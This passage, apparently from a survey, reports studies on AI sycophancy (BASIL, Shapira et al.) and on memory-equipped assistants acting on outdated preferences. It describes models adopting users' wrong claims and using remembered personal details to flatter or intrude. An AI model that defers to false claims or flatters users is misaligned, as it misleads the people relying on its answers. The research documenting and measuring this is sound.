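So far the models have mostly updated too little, but *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with what a user believes, can be seen as updating too much. A user's opinion is often real evidence, so a change of answer isn't enough to show sycophancy. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence by asking a model for the same probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party's opinion, and with the user's opinion. It counts the extra change in log odds between the second and third cases as sycophancy.

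The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an act was moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. For Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the third party with the user multiplied the odds of the favoured answer by about 3.2, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 76%. The factor was 1.9 for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.4 for Mistral 7B and 1.2 for Phi-4. It was less than 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the most capable models tested.

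Atwell and colleagues also compare each answer with the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. The user's opinion generally made the error worse when a model had already updated too far, and usually reduced it, though only by accident, when the model had updated too little.

After Llama 3.2 1B was trained on its own most Bayesian answers, the user's opinion had little more effect than a third party's, with the factor between them falling from 3.2 to 1.1. But the third party's opinion, which had hardly mattered before, now had a large effect, and the user's bare opinion still multiplied the odds by 2.2 compared with no opinion at all.

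The third-party comparison doesn't suit questions about the user's own preferences. If someone says they want tea, their word is much better evidence than a stranger's guess, and an assistant should update more on it.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which are much closer to the assistants in use in late 2026. The researchers took factual questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a credible source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy increased. They deferred to the user about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer as when told that the user would see it. This suggests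 that much of the deference comes from giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence, rather than from seeking approval.

If so, reducing sycophancy may make a model less likely to learn from what it is told. In a further test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while the rates for Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%, respectively. Instructions against sycophancy reduced updating in response to both users and credible sources. In open-weight models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. An assistant that keeps its first answer whatever it is told would score well on a sycophancy test but would learn preferences poorly.

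### Acting on remembered preferences

Assistants with memory carry what they have learned into later conversations, where it may be out of date. Suppose someone says they prefer savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and eventually says they have come to enjoy something sweet. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe the original preference as first established, then uncertain, then revised. In their study of 500 dialogues, people chose the reply that acted directly on the original preference 90% of the time when it was established, 9% when it was uncertain and 6% when it was revised. When it was uncertain or revised, they mostly preferred an assistant that asked, checked, hedged or changed course.

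The researchers then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and four small open models with simulated users. The models took a suitable approach in 83% of replies when the preference was established, 37% when it was uncertain and 48% when it had been revised. GPT-5.4 did best on uncertain and revised preferences, with 62% and 68%. When the models made a mistake, they usually kept acting on the old preference.

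The models could often recognise a better reply. Given four replies, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 82% of the time for uncertain preferences and 84% for revised ones. When told which approach to take, they carried it out 95% of the time. As in the games, they had more trouble acting on what they could recognise. Prompts did not reliably fix this, but training that rewarded the approaches people preferred helped. These models are about a generation older than the leading ones of late 2026.

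Remembering more about a user doesn't always help. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes assistants that bring up personal details where they are irrelevant or intrusive, or use them to flatter. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) points out that an assistant that applies a preference in the wrong context, or doesn't notice that the preference has changed, can repeat the mistake for months. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) separately tests whether an assistant knows what a user prefers and when help is welcome, because an assistant can know the preference and still interrupt at the wrong moment.

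Nobody knows a real user's true θ, so tests of personalisation usually use a written description in place of a person and have a model judge the responses instead of the user, as *RealCompanion* (2026) explains. A high score may therefore show only that one language model agrees with another about an invented user.
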